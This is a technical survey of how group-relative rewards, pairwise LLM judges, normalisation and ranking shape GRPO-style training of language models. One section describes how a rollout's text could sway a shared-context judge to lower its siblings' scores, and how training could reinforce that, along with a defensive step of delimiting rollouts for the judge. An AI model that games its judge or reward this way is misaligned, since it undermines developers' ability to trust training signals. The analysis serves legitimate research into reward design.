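A comparative judge can also favour a rollout because of where it appears in the prompt. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, notes that this effect is strongest when the responses are close in quality. The policy can't exploit it directly, because it doesn't choose where its rollouts appear. If the trainer randomises their order, as Zhou and colleagues do, a preference for the first position only adds noise. That preference becomes a bias when position depends on content. For example, short rollouts tend to finish sooner, so listing rollouts in the order they finish could turn a preference for the first position into a reward for brevity.

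Trainers that judge both orders combine the two verdicts in different ways. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording a tie if the winner changes with the order, while *Reasoning over mathematical objects* averages the scores. In the ArenaRL example, each plan won when it came first, but B had the higher total. The tie rule would discard B's lead and averaging would keep it, whether the lead is real or noise. The survey also describes training judges with rewards for giving the correct verdict and for giving the same verdict in both orders.

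Judging each pair in both orders doesn't make every judge consistent. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a judge's verdicts on three models' answers to the same request formed a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, this happened 4.0% of the time when the three models differed clearly in ability and 8.5% when all three were similar. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, it happened 21% to 23% of the time regardless of how similar the models were. Random verdicts would give 25%, since two of the eight possible sets of three verdicts are cycles.

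Judging each pair in both orders, rather than in one random order, reduced GPT-4-Turbo's cycles by 17% to 44% but slightly increased GPT-3.5-Turbo's. GPT-3.5-Turbo's two verdicts mostly cancelled out because it strongly favored one position, so the winner depended on tiny differences.

Changing the prompt didn't help much either. A checklist slightly reduced the number of cycles. Asking the judge to reason first made it less sensitive to order but produced more cycles, and allowing ties made both problems worse. *ELSPR* (2025) also describes the improvement from new prompts as limited.

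A group of eight rollouts contains 56 sets of three, so a rate of 8.5% means about five cycles per group. Rollouts of one policy may be even more alike than the models in this study, although current judges are probably more consistent than GPT-4-Turbo. A trainer that compares all pairs can repair cycles. One that compares each rollout only with a single anchor would never detect them, but the choice of anchor could still change the order. When Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models by their win rates against a fixed opponent, on average only 61% of the models kept their rank after the opponent was changed.

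### How one rollout can affect another's score

A judge that scores several rollouts in a shared context reads them all before or while it scores each one, so the text of any rollout can affect the scores of the others. This influence is partly the purpose of comparison, and it can't occur when the judge scores each rollout separately.

But the influence can also be unjustified. If one plan wrongly states that a museum closes on Tuesdays, the judge might mark down a sibling that visits it on a Tuesday. A plan might also comment on its own quality or on what a good plan should include, and the judge might apply those comments to the whole group. Training would reinforce such text if it happened to lower the siblings' scores, even if the policy didn't intend that effect.

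In GRPO, lowering every other score in the group by some amount increases a rollout's advantage as much as raising its own score by that amount. Suppose a rollout in a group of eight raises its own score by 0.1. The group mean rises by 0.0125, so the rollout's advantage before division by the standard deviation increases by 0.0875. If it instead lowers the other seven scores by 0.1 each, the mean falls by 0.0875 and its advantage increases by the same amount. In a pairwise call, a rollout can affect only one opponent, but it can do so in every comparison it is part of.

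Tripathi and colleagues measured a related effect by having two Llama 3 judges rank three responses, A, B and C, and then replacing C with another response, D. The replacement reversed the order of A and B in 7% of cases for the larger judge and 11% for the smaller one when C or D came last, and in 14% and 17% when it came first. Some of these reversals may be random variation between calls, but the larger effect in first position suggests that earlier responses influence how the judge reads later ones.

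Developers can run the same check on their own judge by replacing one rollout in a group and scoring the group again. If the other scores all move up or down together, the judge may only have changed its standard. If two of the remaining rollouts swap places, the replaced rollout probably affected their scores for reasons mostly unrelated to their quality. Clearly marking where each rollout begins and ends, and telling the judge to treat everything inside as material to assess, should reduce the risk. The judge can also analyze each rollout separately before comparing them, as in PREPAIR, so that it has at least one analysis of each that the other rollouts could not have influenced.

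## What is lost when only relative quality is rewarded

Verdicts that only rank rollouts against each other lose information, even when the judge is consistent and unbiased. Subtracting the group mean removes the overall level of the scores, whether the judge scored the rollouts separately or together. Converting the scores to ranks also removes the sizes of the gaps between them.

Suppose the policy writes eight Lisbon plans and the trainer rewards them by rank, from 1 for the best to 0 for the worst in equal steps. After normalisation, the advantages are always +1.53, +1.09, +0.65, +0.22, −0.22, −0.65, −1.09 and −1.53. The table compares the advantages of the best and second-best plans in four very different groups:

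| Group | Scores, best to worst | Score minus mean | Divided by standard deviation | From ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All excellent | 0.98, 0.97, … 0.91 | +0.035, +0.025 | +1.53, +1.09 | +1.53, +1.09 |
| All unacceptable | 0.12, 0.11, … 0.05 | +0.035, +0.025 | +1.53, +1.09 | +1.53, +1.09 |
| Nearly identical | 0.507, 0.506, … 0.500 | +0.0035, +0.0025 | +1.53, +1.09 | +1.53, +1.09 |
| One good, seven poor | 0.90, 0.16, 0.15, … 0.10 | +0.67, −0.07 | +2.64, −0.26 | +1.53, +1.09 |

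The excellent and the unacceptable group get the same advantages in every column. Only in the column without division or ranking does the nearly identical group get smaller advantages, a tenth as large. Ranking does the most damage in the last row, where it strongly reinforces a plan that scored 0.16. With only two rollouts, dividing by the standard deviation has the same effect as ranking because only the sign of the difference remains, as Gao and colleagues point out.

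### The best of a bad group

*RLP* (2025) defends the seemingly perverse practice of reinforcing the least bad of several unacceptable attempts. Its method rewards a model's "thoughts" by how much they help it predict the next word, and sometimes every thought in a group makes the prediction worse. *RLP* argues that reinforcing the least harmful one is "not pathological" because the expected reward still rises. For example, if four equally likely plans score 0.20, 0.10, 0.10 and 0, the average is 0.10. Moving five percentage points of probability from the worst plan to the best raises it to 0.11.

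The proof about baselines supports this defence, at least for separate scores that are not divided by the standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) mentions an alternative that compares each response with a constant, so that a group of eight failures produces an update. But if a pass counts as +1 and a failure as −1, the expected update points in the same direction as before and is only noisier.

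The policy can't learn to avoid a fault that every plan in the group shares. If all eight plans put the wheelchair user in a room up a flight of stairs, the update might favour the cheapest plan, but it won't discourage choosing rooms with stairs. The right response might have been to tell the user that no accessible hotel fits the budget, but if no rollout does that, the policy has no example to learn from.

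A hard requirement therefore needs an absolute check. Adding points for passing it, as with RULER's added rewards, doesn't help when every plan fails. The check has to act after the trainer subtracts the mean. For example, the trainer could cap the advantage of any over-budget plan at zero. Niu and colleagues do nearly this with wrong answers, because relative advantages can conflict with correctness.

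Training is also harder to monitor when rewards don't measure absolute quality. Ranks and win rates among attempts at the same scenario have the same average at every step, even if the model improves. When a judge scores the attempts together, scores may rise only because the judge has adjusted its standard to the group. Developers therefore need a separate evaluation with fixed requests and a fixed way of scoring, such as a rubric or a set of anchors.

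### When the rollouts barely differ

*GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) enlarges small differences on purpose, although the full-strength update in the nearly identical group looks like an unwanted side effect. It takes a conventional reward model's scores, keeps only their order, and spaces the advantages evenly from +2 to −2.

One argument is that reward models learn from comparisons, so they are more reliable about which answer is better than about how much better it is. This is plausible, because a large score gap in a Bradley-Terry model, like a pairwise judge's high confidence, needn't mean that one answer is much better.

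Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using eight rollouts per prompt. On a summarisation task, the largest model trained with GOPO took 100 steps to match the validation reward that GRPO reached by the end of its run. At that point, a language-model judge preferred its summaries to those of the finished GRPO policy 52% of the time, so the two were about equally good. Both methods used the same reward model, so a better reward model can't explain the faster progress. But GOPO's advantages are typically about 31% larger than GRPO's, which weakens the penalty for drifting away from the starting model and may explain part of the speed.

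If the small differences are noise, the trainer should ignore them, most simply by allowing ties. This works if all eight plans tie, but a partial tie can amplify the noise. Suppose the judge ties seven plans and puts the eighth slightly ahead. If tied plans share the average of their places, the leader's normalised advantage is +2.65, compared with +1.53 in a full ranking. Without division by the standard deviation, the leader gets +0.5 in both cases, and the seven tied plans get only −0.07 each. The pairwise judges that Tripathi and colleagues tested rarely declared ties, even when they should have.

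The trainer can instead drop a group, or weaken its update, when there is little evidence that its rollouts differ in quality. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) gives each rollout's reward a reliability weight and skips groups whose total weight is zero. In the other groups, halving all the weights halves the advantages, so a doubtful group has less influence on the policy. With a language-model judge, a developer could estimate reliability by scoring the same group several times and checking whether scores vary more between plans than between repeated scorings of the same plan.

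### How the division weights easy and hard scenarios

Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much each scenario counts in training. For pass-or-fail rewards, Bay and Yearick work out the effect exactly. If k of N rollouts succeed, the standard deviation is

$$s \;=\; \frac{\sqrt{k(N-k)}}{N}$$

and the scenario's update is

$$\text{with division: } s\,(\bar S_+ - \bar S_-) \qquad\qquad \text{without: } s^2\,(\bar S_+ - \bar S_-)$$

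where $\bar S_+$ is the average direction that makes the successful rollouts more likely and $\bar S_-$ the same for the failures. For groups of eight, the multipliers are:

| Successes out of 8 | With division | Without division |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

An evenly split group has the largest multiplier with or without the division. But a group with one success has 66% of that multiplier with the division and 44% without it, so the division shifts weight towards very hard and very easy scenarios.

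With large groups, GRPO in effect maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is the success rate on a scenario, instead of the average of $p$ itself. Bay and Yearick credit this result to earlier work. The slope of this function is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 4.6 at 5% or 95%. Going from 5% to 6% on one scenario therefore counts a little more than twice as much as going from 50% to 51% on another.

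Dividing by the standard deviation of each question's rewards creates what Liu and colleagues call a question-level difficulty bias. The policy gradient they derive for the average reward contains no standard deviation. They note that reinforcement learning often normalises advantages, but usually across a whole batch, which doesn't change the relative weights of the questions. Their method, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), therefore calculates advantages by subtracting the mean reward, without dividing by the standard deviation.

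GRPO averages each rollout's loss over its length, so it discourages long wrong answers less per token than short ones. Dr. GRPO removes this averaging too. In experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on maths problems, Dr. GRPO produced much shorter wrong answers, as one would expect from removing the averaging. Because the experiments made both changes at once, they don't show the effect of dropping the standard deviation alone.

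In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) defend dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards as an automatic adjustment of the step size. When a policy almost always fails or almost always succeeds at a question, its success rate curves little as the parameters change, so the optimiser can safely take a longer step. They prove that the variance of the reward limits this curvature, assuming that each question has exactly one correct answer. Their main proof that GRPO converges faster with the division also assumes that training on one question doesn't affect the others. In their experiments, the division helped a 1.5-billion-parameter model, mostly in the middle of training, but made no statistically significant difference to a 7-billion-parameter model.

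Other results are also mixed. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model on grade-school maths for 80 steps. Dr. GRPO scored 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, and the standard method scored 52.6%. The average gain of about 1 point is smaller than the 1.5-point difference between the two runs. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports that dropping only the division raised its measure of how honestly a model expresses uncertainty by 0.06 on average.

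Whether a scenario produces any update may matter more than the division. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) measured both with groups of eight. When hard prompts produced a usable group, the division scaled up their advantages by only 17% more than those of easy prompts. But hard prompts produced usable groups in an average of 2.1 training steps per run, compared with 5.3 for easy prompts.

Bay and Yearick found something similar in Big-Math, a set of 215,608 maths problems with success rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In groups of eight attempts, 44% of the problems would produce no update. With very large groups, the division would raise the share of the update going to problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulated training run with groups of eight, that share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%, because the attempts at such problems so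 often all succeeded or all failed.

In the simulation, hard problems also did better with the division. The hardest quarter reached an average success rate of 99% with it and 88% without it. But each simulated problem had its own single parameter, so progress on one could not affect the others. The division also at least doubles every update in groups of eight, so if both runs used the same learning rate, part of the gap comes from larger steps.

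The argument against dividing by the standard deviation is stronger when the rewards are a judge's scores. With pass-or-fail rewards and eight rollouts, a standard deviation above zero is at least 0.33, so dividing can at most triple an advantage. A judge's scores can have a standard deviation of 0.01, and dividing then multiplies differences that may be noise by 100. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that dividing by such small standard deviations can make gradients unstable. With ranks and no ties, dividing hardly matters, because every group of the same size has the same standard deviation. Every scenario then has equal weight, including those where the plans barely differ.

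### Where ranking repairs calibration

Discarding the gaps between scores can also help, because their size is sometimes arbitrary. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth Solutions Can Improve LLMs* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trained models on AtCoder Heuristic Contests, programming competitions for problems whose best solution nobody knows. A typical task is to find a short route through many cities. A program can check that a route is valid and measure its length.

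The policy wrote 16 programs per problem, and the trainer ran each on the same ten hidden test instances. If the reward is the average score, large instances can dominate it, because their scores may be in the thousands while those on small instances are in the tens. Suppose program A scores 9,500 on one large instance and 20 on each of nine small ones, while B scores 8,800 and 60. A has the higher average, 968 to 934, although B scored three times as high on nine of the ten instances. Lin and colleagues call this *scale dominance*. Their method, RiVER, ranks the programs on each instance separately and then averages the resulting rewards, so B gets the higher reward.

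Ranking doesn't solve the second problem, *frequency dominance*. Suppose the policy writes 16 programs, and an excellent one ranks first while six variants of a mediocre one take places two to seven. With evenly spaced ranks, the best program has an advantage of +1.63 and the six variants have a total of +5.21. The update therefore pushes the policy harder towards the mediocre approach. Any policy gradient has this problem, because it reinforces a common, above-average behaviour more often than a rare, excellent one. The policy may stop producing the rare program before it has learned to prefer it.

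RiVER therefore separates the winner from the rest. On each instance, a program with rank k in a group of N earns

$$\begin{cases} -1 & \text{if it crashes, runs out of time or gives an invalid answer} \\ +1 & \text{if it is the sole winner} \\ \operatorname{clip}\!\left(\dfrac{N-1-k}{N-3},\,0,\,1\right) - 0.5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where clip keeps the fraction between 0 and 1. In the example, the winner now gets +1 and the six variants a total of +1.85. The variants still receive more reinforcement altogether, but less than twice as much instead of more than three times.

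The average over the ten instances becomes the advantage, without subtracting a mean or dividing by a standard deviation. This avoids two of the problems described above. If all 16 programs are invalid, they all get −1, so the policy doesn't learn to imitate the least bad one. If all 16 are valid and tie, each takes the average rank of 8.5 and gets 0. The same rule gives two programs that tie for first place only +0.5 each, so copies of one solution don't all earn the winner's reward.

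Lin and colleagues trained two models on 12 contest problems and compared several rewards. ALE-Bench uses earlier contests of the same kind and gives a rating like a human contestant's. LiveCodeBench and USACO have ordinary programming problems with right and wrong answers, and the table gives accuracy on them in per cent:

| Reward | ALE rating, GLM-Z1-9B | ALE rating, Qwen3-8B | LiveCodeBench v5, Qwen | LiveCodeBench v6, Qwen | USACO, Qwen |
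|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 805 | 845 | 56.1 | 49.2 | 40.4 |
| Average raw score | 886 | 903 | 56.7 | 49.3 | 40.2 |
| Scores normalised per instance | 929 | 935 | 55.7 | 49.3 | 39.6 |
| Evenly spaced ranks per instance | 931 | 960 | 56.7 | 49.1 | 39.7 |
| RiVER | 962 | 987 | 58.3 | 51.4 | 43.3 |

Comparing programs within each instance clearly helped, but this didn't require ranking them. Normalising the scores per instance, which keeps the relative sizes of the gaps, raised the ratings by 43 and 32 points over raw scores. Replacing the normalised scores with ranks added 2 points for GLM but 25 for Qwen. The extra reward for the winner added about 30 points for each model.

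Lin and colleagues conclude that training with raw scores doesn't build skills that carry over to ordinary programming problems. The Qwen results fit that conclusion, but GLM's accuracy on LiveCodeBench v5 rose from 49.2% to 53.3% with raw scores, most of the way to RiVER's 54.7%.

To track progress during training, the team ran the programs on a fixed set of separate test instances and recorded the best score so far. Training with RiVER produced better programs than the alternatives, or produced them sooner, on eight of the 12 problems.

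### Rewards for selection, rank and margin

A trainer can also combine ranks with margins. Lai, Lin and colleagues (2026) did so in *MetaStrategy* for the homepage of Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. Their policy writes settings for the system that ranks products, such as how much weight to give to clicks and to sales. A trained evaluator then scores the resulting list and about ten lists from the existing system, and picks one.

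The team trained on logged requests, which they ran again through the current system. The evaluator and the data it uses can change between runs, so the same list might score differently on another day. Lai and colleagues therefore compare only lists from the same run. If the policy's list scores u, the existing system's standard list scores $u_0$, and M lists compete, the three rewards are:

- **Selection:** 1 if the evaluator picks the policy's list, and 0 otherwise.
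- **Rank:** the share of the other M − 1 lists that score lower.
- **Margin:** $(u - u_0)/|u_0|$, limited to a fixed range so that extreme scores don't dominate.

Suppose the standard list scores 1.00, the best of the ten existing lists scores 1.10 and none scores below 0.90. Four sets of settings for the same request might then earn:

| Score of the policy's list | Selection | Rank | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
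| 1.30 | 1 | 1 | +0.30 |
| 1.11 | 1 | 1 | +0.11 |
| 1.09 | 0 | 0.9 | +0.09 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0 | −0.20 |

Selection matches what the shop cares about, but it treats 1.09 and 0.80 as equally bad. Rank separates those two but can't distinguish a narrow win from a clear one. The margin distinguishes all four, but it depends on the evaluator's judgment of how far apart they are. The training reward is a weighted sum of selection, rank and margin.

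GRPO then normalises that sum across several sets of settings for the same request, so the update still loses the absolute level. Even if every set beats the standard list, GRPO discourages the worst one. But the margin over the standard list doesn't depend on the other sets in the group, so a rising average margin can show progress as long as the list stays the same.

In a week-long test in July 2026, the evaluator picked the new system's list for 27.9% of requests. Clicks rose by 2.1% and the value of sales by 2.8%. Lai and colleagues always trained with all three rewards, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

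The combined reward didn't stop the policy from giving most requests the same answer. When a 4-billion-parameter model was trained on it directly, 76.8% of its valid outputs used the same one of 625 possible combinations of weights for four business goals. The team then added the policy's most frequent settings to the competing lists, so that it had to beat them to earn the reward. The share fell to 41.2%, and the evaluator picked the policy's list for 11.3% of requests, up from 7.9%.

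## What a policy learns when its reward depends on the other rollouts

When a rollout's reward is its win rate against its siblings, a verdict that raises one Lisbon plan's reward also lowers another's. The siblings' average reward therefore depends on the rollout it is subtracted from, so the usual proof that subtracting a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged does not apply.

Suppose a group has two plans, and the winner gets 1 and the loser 0. A constant baseline of 0.5 would give advantages of +0.5 and −0.5, while the leave-one-out baseline gives +1 and −1. The winner's baseline is 0 because the winner won, so it doesn't measure how hard the request was, and subtracting it counts the win twice.

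### A rollout's own reward and its effect on the others

Gao and colleagues worked out what the expected update becomes in such cases. For a rollout y, let own(y) be the reward it can expect among randomly sampled siblings, and let ext(y) be the total reward that those siblings can expect when y is in their group. If the reward treats all siblings alike, the expected update points in the direction

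$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\big(\text{own}(y) + \alpha\,\text{ext}(y)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big], \qquad \alpha = -\frac{1}{N-1}$$

for both RLOO and GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. (The paper writes K for the group size N.) With a baseline that doesn't depend on the group at all, α is 0. To raise the group's average reward, α would have to be +1, because a rollout contributes to that average both through its own reward and through its effect on the others.

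The proof uses the product of sibling j's reward and rollout i's gradient term. Holding rollout i fixed at y and averaging over everything else replaces the sibling's reward with its expected value given y. The sum of these expected values over all N − 1 siblings is ext(y), and the leave-one-out baseline subtracts 1/(N − 1) of that sum. When each reward depends only on its own rollout, ext(y) is the same for every y, so it contributes nothing to the expected gradient, as in the ordinary proof.

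A developer might want to credit a rollout with its own reward, or with everything it does for the group. A negative α instead credits it for lowering its siblings' rewards, and it is hard to see why anyone would want that.

### When the rewards always add up to the same total

The win rates in a group always add up to N/2, so whatever one rollout gains, its siblings lose. In the formula, ext(y) equals N/2 − own(y), and

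$$\text{own}(y) + \alpha\,\text{ext}(y) \;=\; (1-\alpha)\,\text{own}(y) + \text{constant}$$

With α = 1, only the constant is left, because the average reward is always one half, whatever the policy. With GRPO's α, the factor is N/(N − 1), and the update still moves the policy towards plans that tend to beat the current policy's other plans, even though the average reward can't change.

If win rates are the whole reward, the factor N/(N − 1) affects only the size of the step, which is why Gao and colleagues class Pref-GRPO's reward as harmless. But the factor matters when a developer adds an absolute reward. Suppose the judge always prefers plans that exceed the budget, because their hotels are nicer, and calls two plans of the same kind a tie. Against randomly chosen plans from the policy, an over-budget plan's expected win rate is 0.5 higher than that of a plan within budget. A bonus of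 0.6 for staying within budget should be enough to outweigh this advantage.

Within a group, however, no plan is compared with itself, so an over-budget plan faces one fewer over-budget opponent than a plan within budget does. This widens the gap in win rates to 0.57 in a group of eight, 0.67 in a group of four and 1 in a group of two. With the same bonus of 0.6, the policy learns to stay within budget if the groups have eight rollouts and to overspend if they have four. Dividing the advantages by the standard deviation doesn't help, because it can't change their signs.

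### When rollouts earn a bonus for being different

Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's outputs more alike, so some developers add a bonus for rollouts that differ from the others in their group. With groups of two, this bonus has no effect on training. If one Lisbon plan goes by train and the other by plane, both receive the bonus, and subtracting the group mean removes it from their advantages. If the plans are identical, neither receives it.

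In larger groups some of the bonus survives. The table shows how much each kind of reward counts in the expected update, relative to an absolute reward with a weight of 1:

| Update | α | Win rate | Diversity bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the group's average reward | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Baseline from outside the group | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, N = 8 | −1/7 | 8/7 | 6/7 |
| GRPO, N = 4 | −1/3 | 4/3 | 2/3 |
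| GRPO, N = 2 | −1 | 2 | 0 |

GRPO gives the diversity bonus less weight than it would have in the update that would raise the group's average reward. The bonus gets 3/7 of that weight with eight rollouts, 1/3 with four and none with two, and only about half even in very large groups. A developer can compensate by making the bonus larger, three times as large for groups of four, but no multiplier helps with groups of two. A multiplier also doesn't help in general when the bonus is multiplied by each response's quality, as in some published methods.

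GAPO, a method that penalises answers for being common within the group, uses a reward formula that doesn't contain the policy's parameters. The siblings' rewards still depend on the rollout whose gradient they multiply, which breaks the proof that the usual estimator is unbiased. Gao and colleagues report that the GAPO paper nonetheless defends the estimator as unbiased because the formula doesn't contain those parameters.

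### Crediting rollouts with what they add

Team-GRPO, the remedy that Gao and colleagues propose, changes the advantage to

$$A_i \;=\; R(G) \;-\; \frac{N}{N-1}\,R(G \setminus y_i)$$

where R(G) is the total reward of the group, and the second R is the total after removing rollout i and computing the rewards again. The result is N times the amount by which rollout i raises the group's mean reward. Because the recomputed total doesn't depend on rollout i, the ordinary baseline proof applies again. With two rollouts, removing one leaves nothing to compare the other with, so the method estimates the baseline from the remaining rollout and the rest of the batch.

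If the reward comes from pairwise distances, the trainer can recompute it with each rollout left out in turn, without any new model calls. A judge that reads the whole group would need N extra calls, one per rollout. Leaving rollouts out is useless for win rates, since the total falls from N/2 to (N − 1)/2 whichever rollout is removed, which makes every advantage zero.

The team tested the method on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions with the distribution of answers in many countries. The policy, a Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters, answered as a randomly chosen adult from a given country. Each answer earned twice the share of real respondents who gave it, minus the share of sibling rollouts that gave the same answer. A policy maximises its average reward by matching the country's distribution.

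With two rollouts, the penalty for agreeing cancels because it falls equally on both. Only the reward for popular answers remains, so GRPO should drive the policy to the majority answer. If a country is split 60 to 40 on a question, the theory predicts that the policy will give the majority answer 100% of the time with groups of two, 80% with groups of four and 73% with groups of eight. A baseline from outside the group would lead to 70%, and Team-GRPO to the correct 60%.

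The results on 510 new questions followed this pattern. The untrained model had a squared error of 0.197, and the trained models had the following errors:

| Method | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.491 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| Baseline from outside the group | 0.131 | – | – |
| Team-GRPO | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.077 |

GRPO with groups of two made the model reflect public opinion much less accurately than it had before training. Dividing by the standard deviation made the error slightly larger. In a separate test where the team could read the policy's probabilities directly, all 12 runs with a predicted end point finished very close to it.

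On open-ended prompts, the better training method depends on how many responses the user will read. Team-GRPO was trained with groups of two and a reward that multiplied quality by diversity. Among ten answers to the same prompt, the number of clearly different ones fell from 4.33 to 2.65 with GRPO and rose to 4.56 with Team-GRPO. Asked for a random prime number between 1 and 50, the GRPO policy gave 23 in seven of ten answers. But the quality score of the first answer rose from 7.58 to 9.04 with GRPO and only to 8.51 with Team-GRPO, so GRPO would be better for someone who wants a single good answer.

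### The case for a contest

For some researchers, beating the current policy is what a rollout should be rewarded for. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reward each rollout by its win rate against others from the same policy. Their goal is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time:

$$\pi^\star \;=\; \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\;\Pr(\pi \text{ beats } \pi')$$

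Social choice theorists call this the *minimax winner*, and in game theory it is a Nash equilibrium. Swamy and colleagues use own(y) for win rates as their reward, so GRPO with win rates alone already pushes the policy in the direction they want.

People's preferences may not fit any set of scores. Suppose customers rank three Lisbon plans, A, B and C, from best to worst. A third rank them A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Each customer is consistent, but two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. To match these majorities, a reward model would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A, which is impossible. If a policy always chooses the same plan, there is another plan that two-thirds of customers prefer. If it chooses each plan a third of the time, no rival policy beats it more than half the time.

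A contest also has no drawback when preferences are consistent. If one plan beats every other, always choosing that plan is the minimax winner. Swamy and colleagues prove that their method finds a clear winner especially fast.

They also object that when two options each please half of the raters, a tiny error can make a reward model favor one of them. A contest doesn't prevent this. In an exact tie, every mixture of the two options is a minimax winner, including always choosing the same one. If 51% prefer the train, the minimax winner always takes the train. A developer who wants the policy to reflect the spread of opinion needs a reward like the one for GlobalOpinionQA.

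The experiments used simulated robots and small artificial games, not language models. Win rates worked at least as well as a continually updated reward model when the true preferences came from a consistent reward. They did noticeably worse on some tasks when the team reversed some verdicts at random, probably because fitting a reward model averages out some of the noise.

### Why the updates can go round in circles

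The guarantee in Swamy and colleagues' main theorem applies to the average of all the policies during training, and the last policy can be far from the minimax winner. For example, suppose the judge reports the majority's verdict, so plan A always beats plan B, B always beats C and C always beats A. A plan's payoff is the chance that it beats a random plan from the current policy minus the chance that it loses. At each step, the trainer multiplies each plan's probability by e to the power of its payoff, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to one. This is the paper's update for single-step tasks, with a large step size to keep the example short.

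The policy starts by choosing A 40% of the time and B and C 30% each. C beats the most common plan, so C gains. Once C is common, B gains, and once B is common, A gains. The last column gives the best strategy against the policy at that moment, counting ties as half a win:

| Step | A | B | C | Best counter-strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% | 30% | Always C, wins 55% |
| 4 | 28% | 27% | 45% | Always B, wins 59% |
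| 8 | 22% | 54% | 24% | Always A, wins 65% |
| 13 | 67% | 12% | 21% | Always C, wins 77% |

After 13 steps the policy has completed a full cycle and is easier to beat than it was at the start. Yet the average of the 14 policies from start to finish chooses the plans 37%, 34% and 29% of the time, and no strategy wins more than about 52% against it. A curve of average win rates among siblings would not show the cycle or how easy either policy is to beat.

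Smaller steps slow the outward drift but don't stop the circling. *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann* (Boone and Piliouras, 2019) studies replicator dynamics, the limit of infinitely small steps. In that limit, the policy in this game travels round a closed loop and never gets closer to the equal mixture. With finite steps, it spirals outwards. Sampling adds to the problem. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) finds that when updates rely on sampled play, the players spend most of their time close to a single fixed choice, even in games whose equilibrium is a mixture.

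Swamy and colleagues saw the circling in a simulation of a four-legged robot. They designed the preferences so that each direction the robot could walk in lost to the directions just ahead of it on the circle. During training, the robot's end position kept going around in full circles, and the end positions were spread evenly only when averaged over time.

In language-model training, the harm from cycles depends on which plans form them. Strong judges produce few cycles, mostly among answers of similar quality, and users lose little if the policy circles among three equally good itineraries. The danger is greater when the judge rewards a series of superficial habits, each of which beats the last. Developers can look for this by comparing the current policy with saved earlier versions. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) points out that self-play assumes a policy that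 beats its predecessor also beats all earlier ones, and that this assumption fails when there are cycles.

Fixed anchors stop the circling because each plan's reward no longer changes with the policy. But the choice of anchor then determines which plan the policy learns. With plan A as the only anchor, the policy would learn to always choose C, even though C loses every comparison with B.

### Holding the policy near a reference

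Deploying the average policy would require storing many versions of the model and picking one at random for each request. In practice, Swamy and colleagues keep the version that does best on validation data. Another option is to penalise the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) includes this penalty in the contest and measures the movement with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

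*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) analyses the simplest version, in which the policy writes two responses and the judge picks one. The update is the same as RLOO with a group of two. The paper proves that the last policy converges if the penalty is strong enough. In small artificial games with a weak penalty, the policy improved unevenly and sometimes became easier to beat as training went on. The paper leaves open whether training a neural network needs a penalty as strong as the proof requires.

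A strong penalty also keeps the policy from improving much. The team therefore adds a second penalty, which pulls the policy towards a slowly updated average of its own recent parameters. This steadies each step, while the average can keep moving. In a test with Gemma-3-4B, judged by a separate, larger model, the resulting policy won 56.3% of comparisons with one trained without the second penalty and 53.4% with one trained by Online DPO, another preference method. The team didn't measure circling in the language model, so the second penalty may have helped for some other reason.

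### Where GRPO settles when scores are separate

GRPO can reward a rollout for beating the others in its group, even when a judge scores each rollout alone. In groups of two, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the order of the scores. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that the reward part of GRPO's objective is then the same as in Nash learning, up to constants.

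They also derive the policy at which GRPO stops changing when it includes a penalty of strength β for leaving the reference policy. In standard training on human feedback, the final policy is

$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

so a plan's probability grows exponentially with its score. For GRPO it is

$$\pi(y) \;=\; \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{1 - a(y)/\beta}$$

where a(y) is the advantage that y can expect, after division by the standard deviation, in a group sampled from the final policy. The derivation ignores clipping, a limit on the size of each update, and assumes that the policy can take any distribution.

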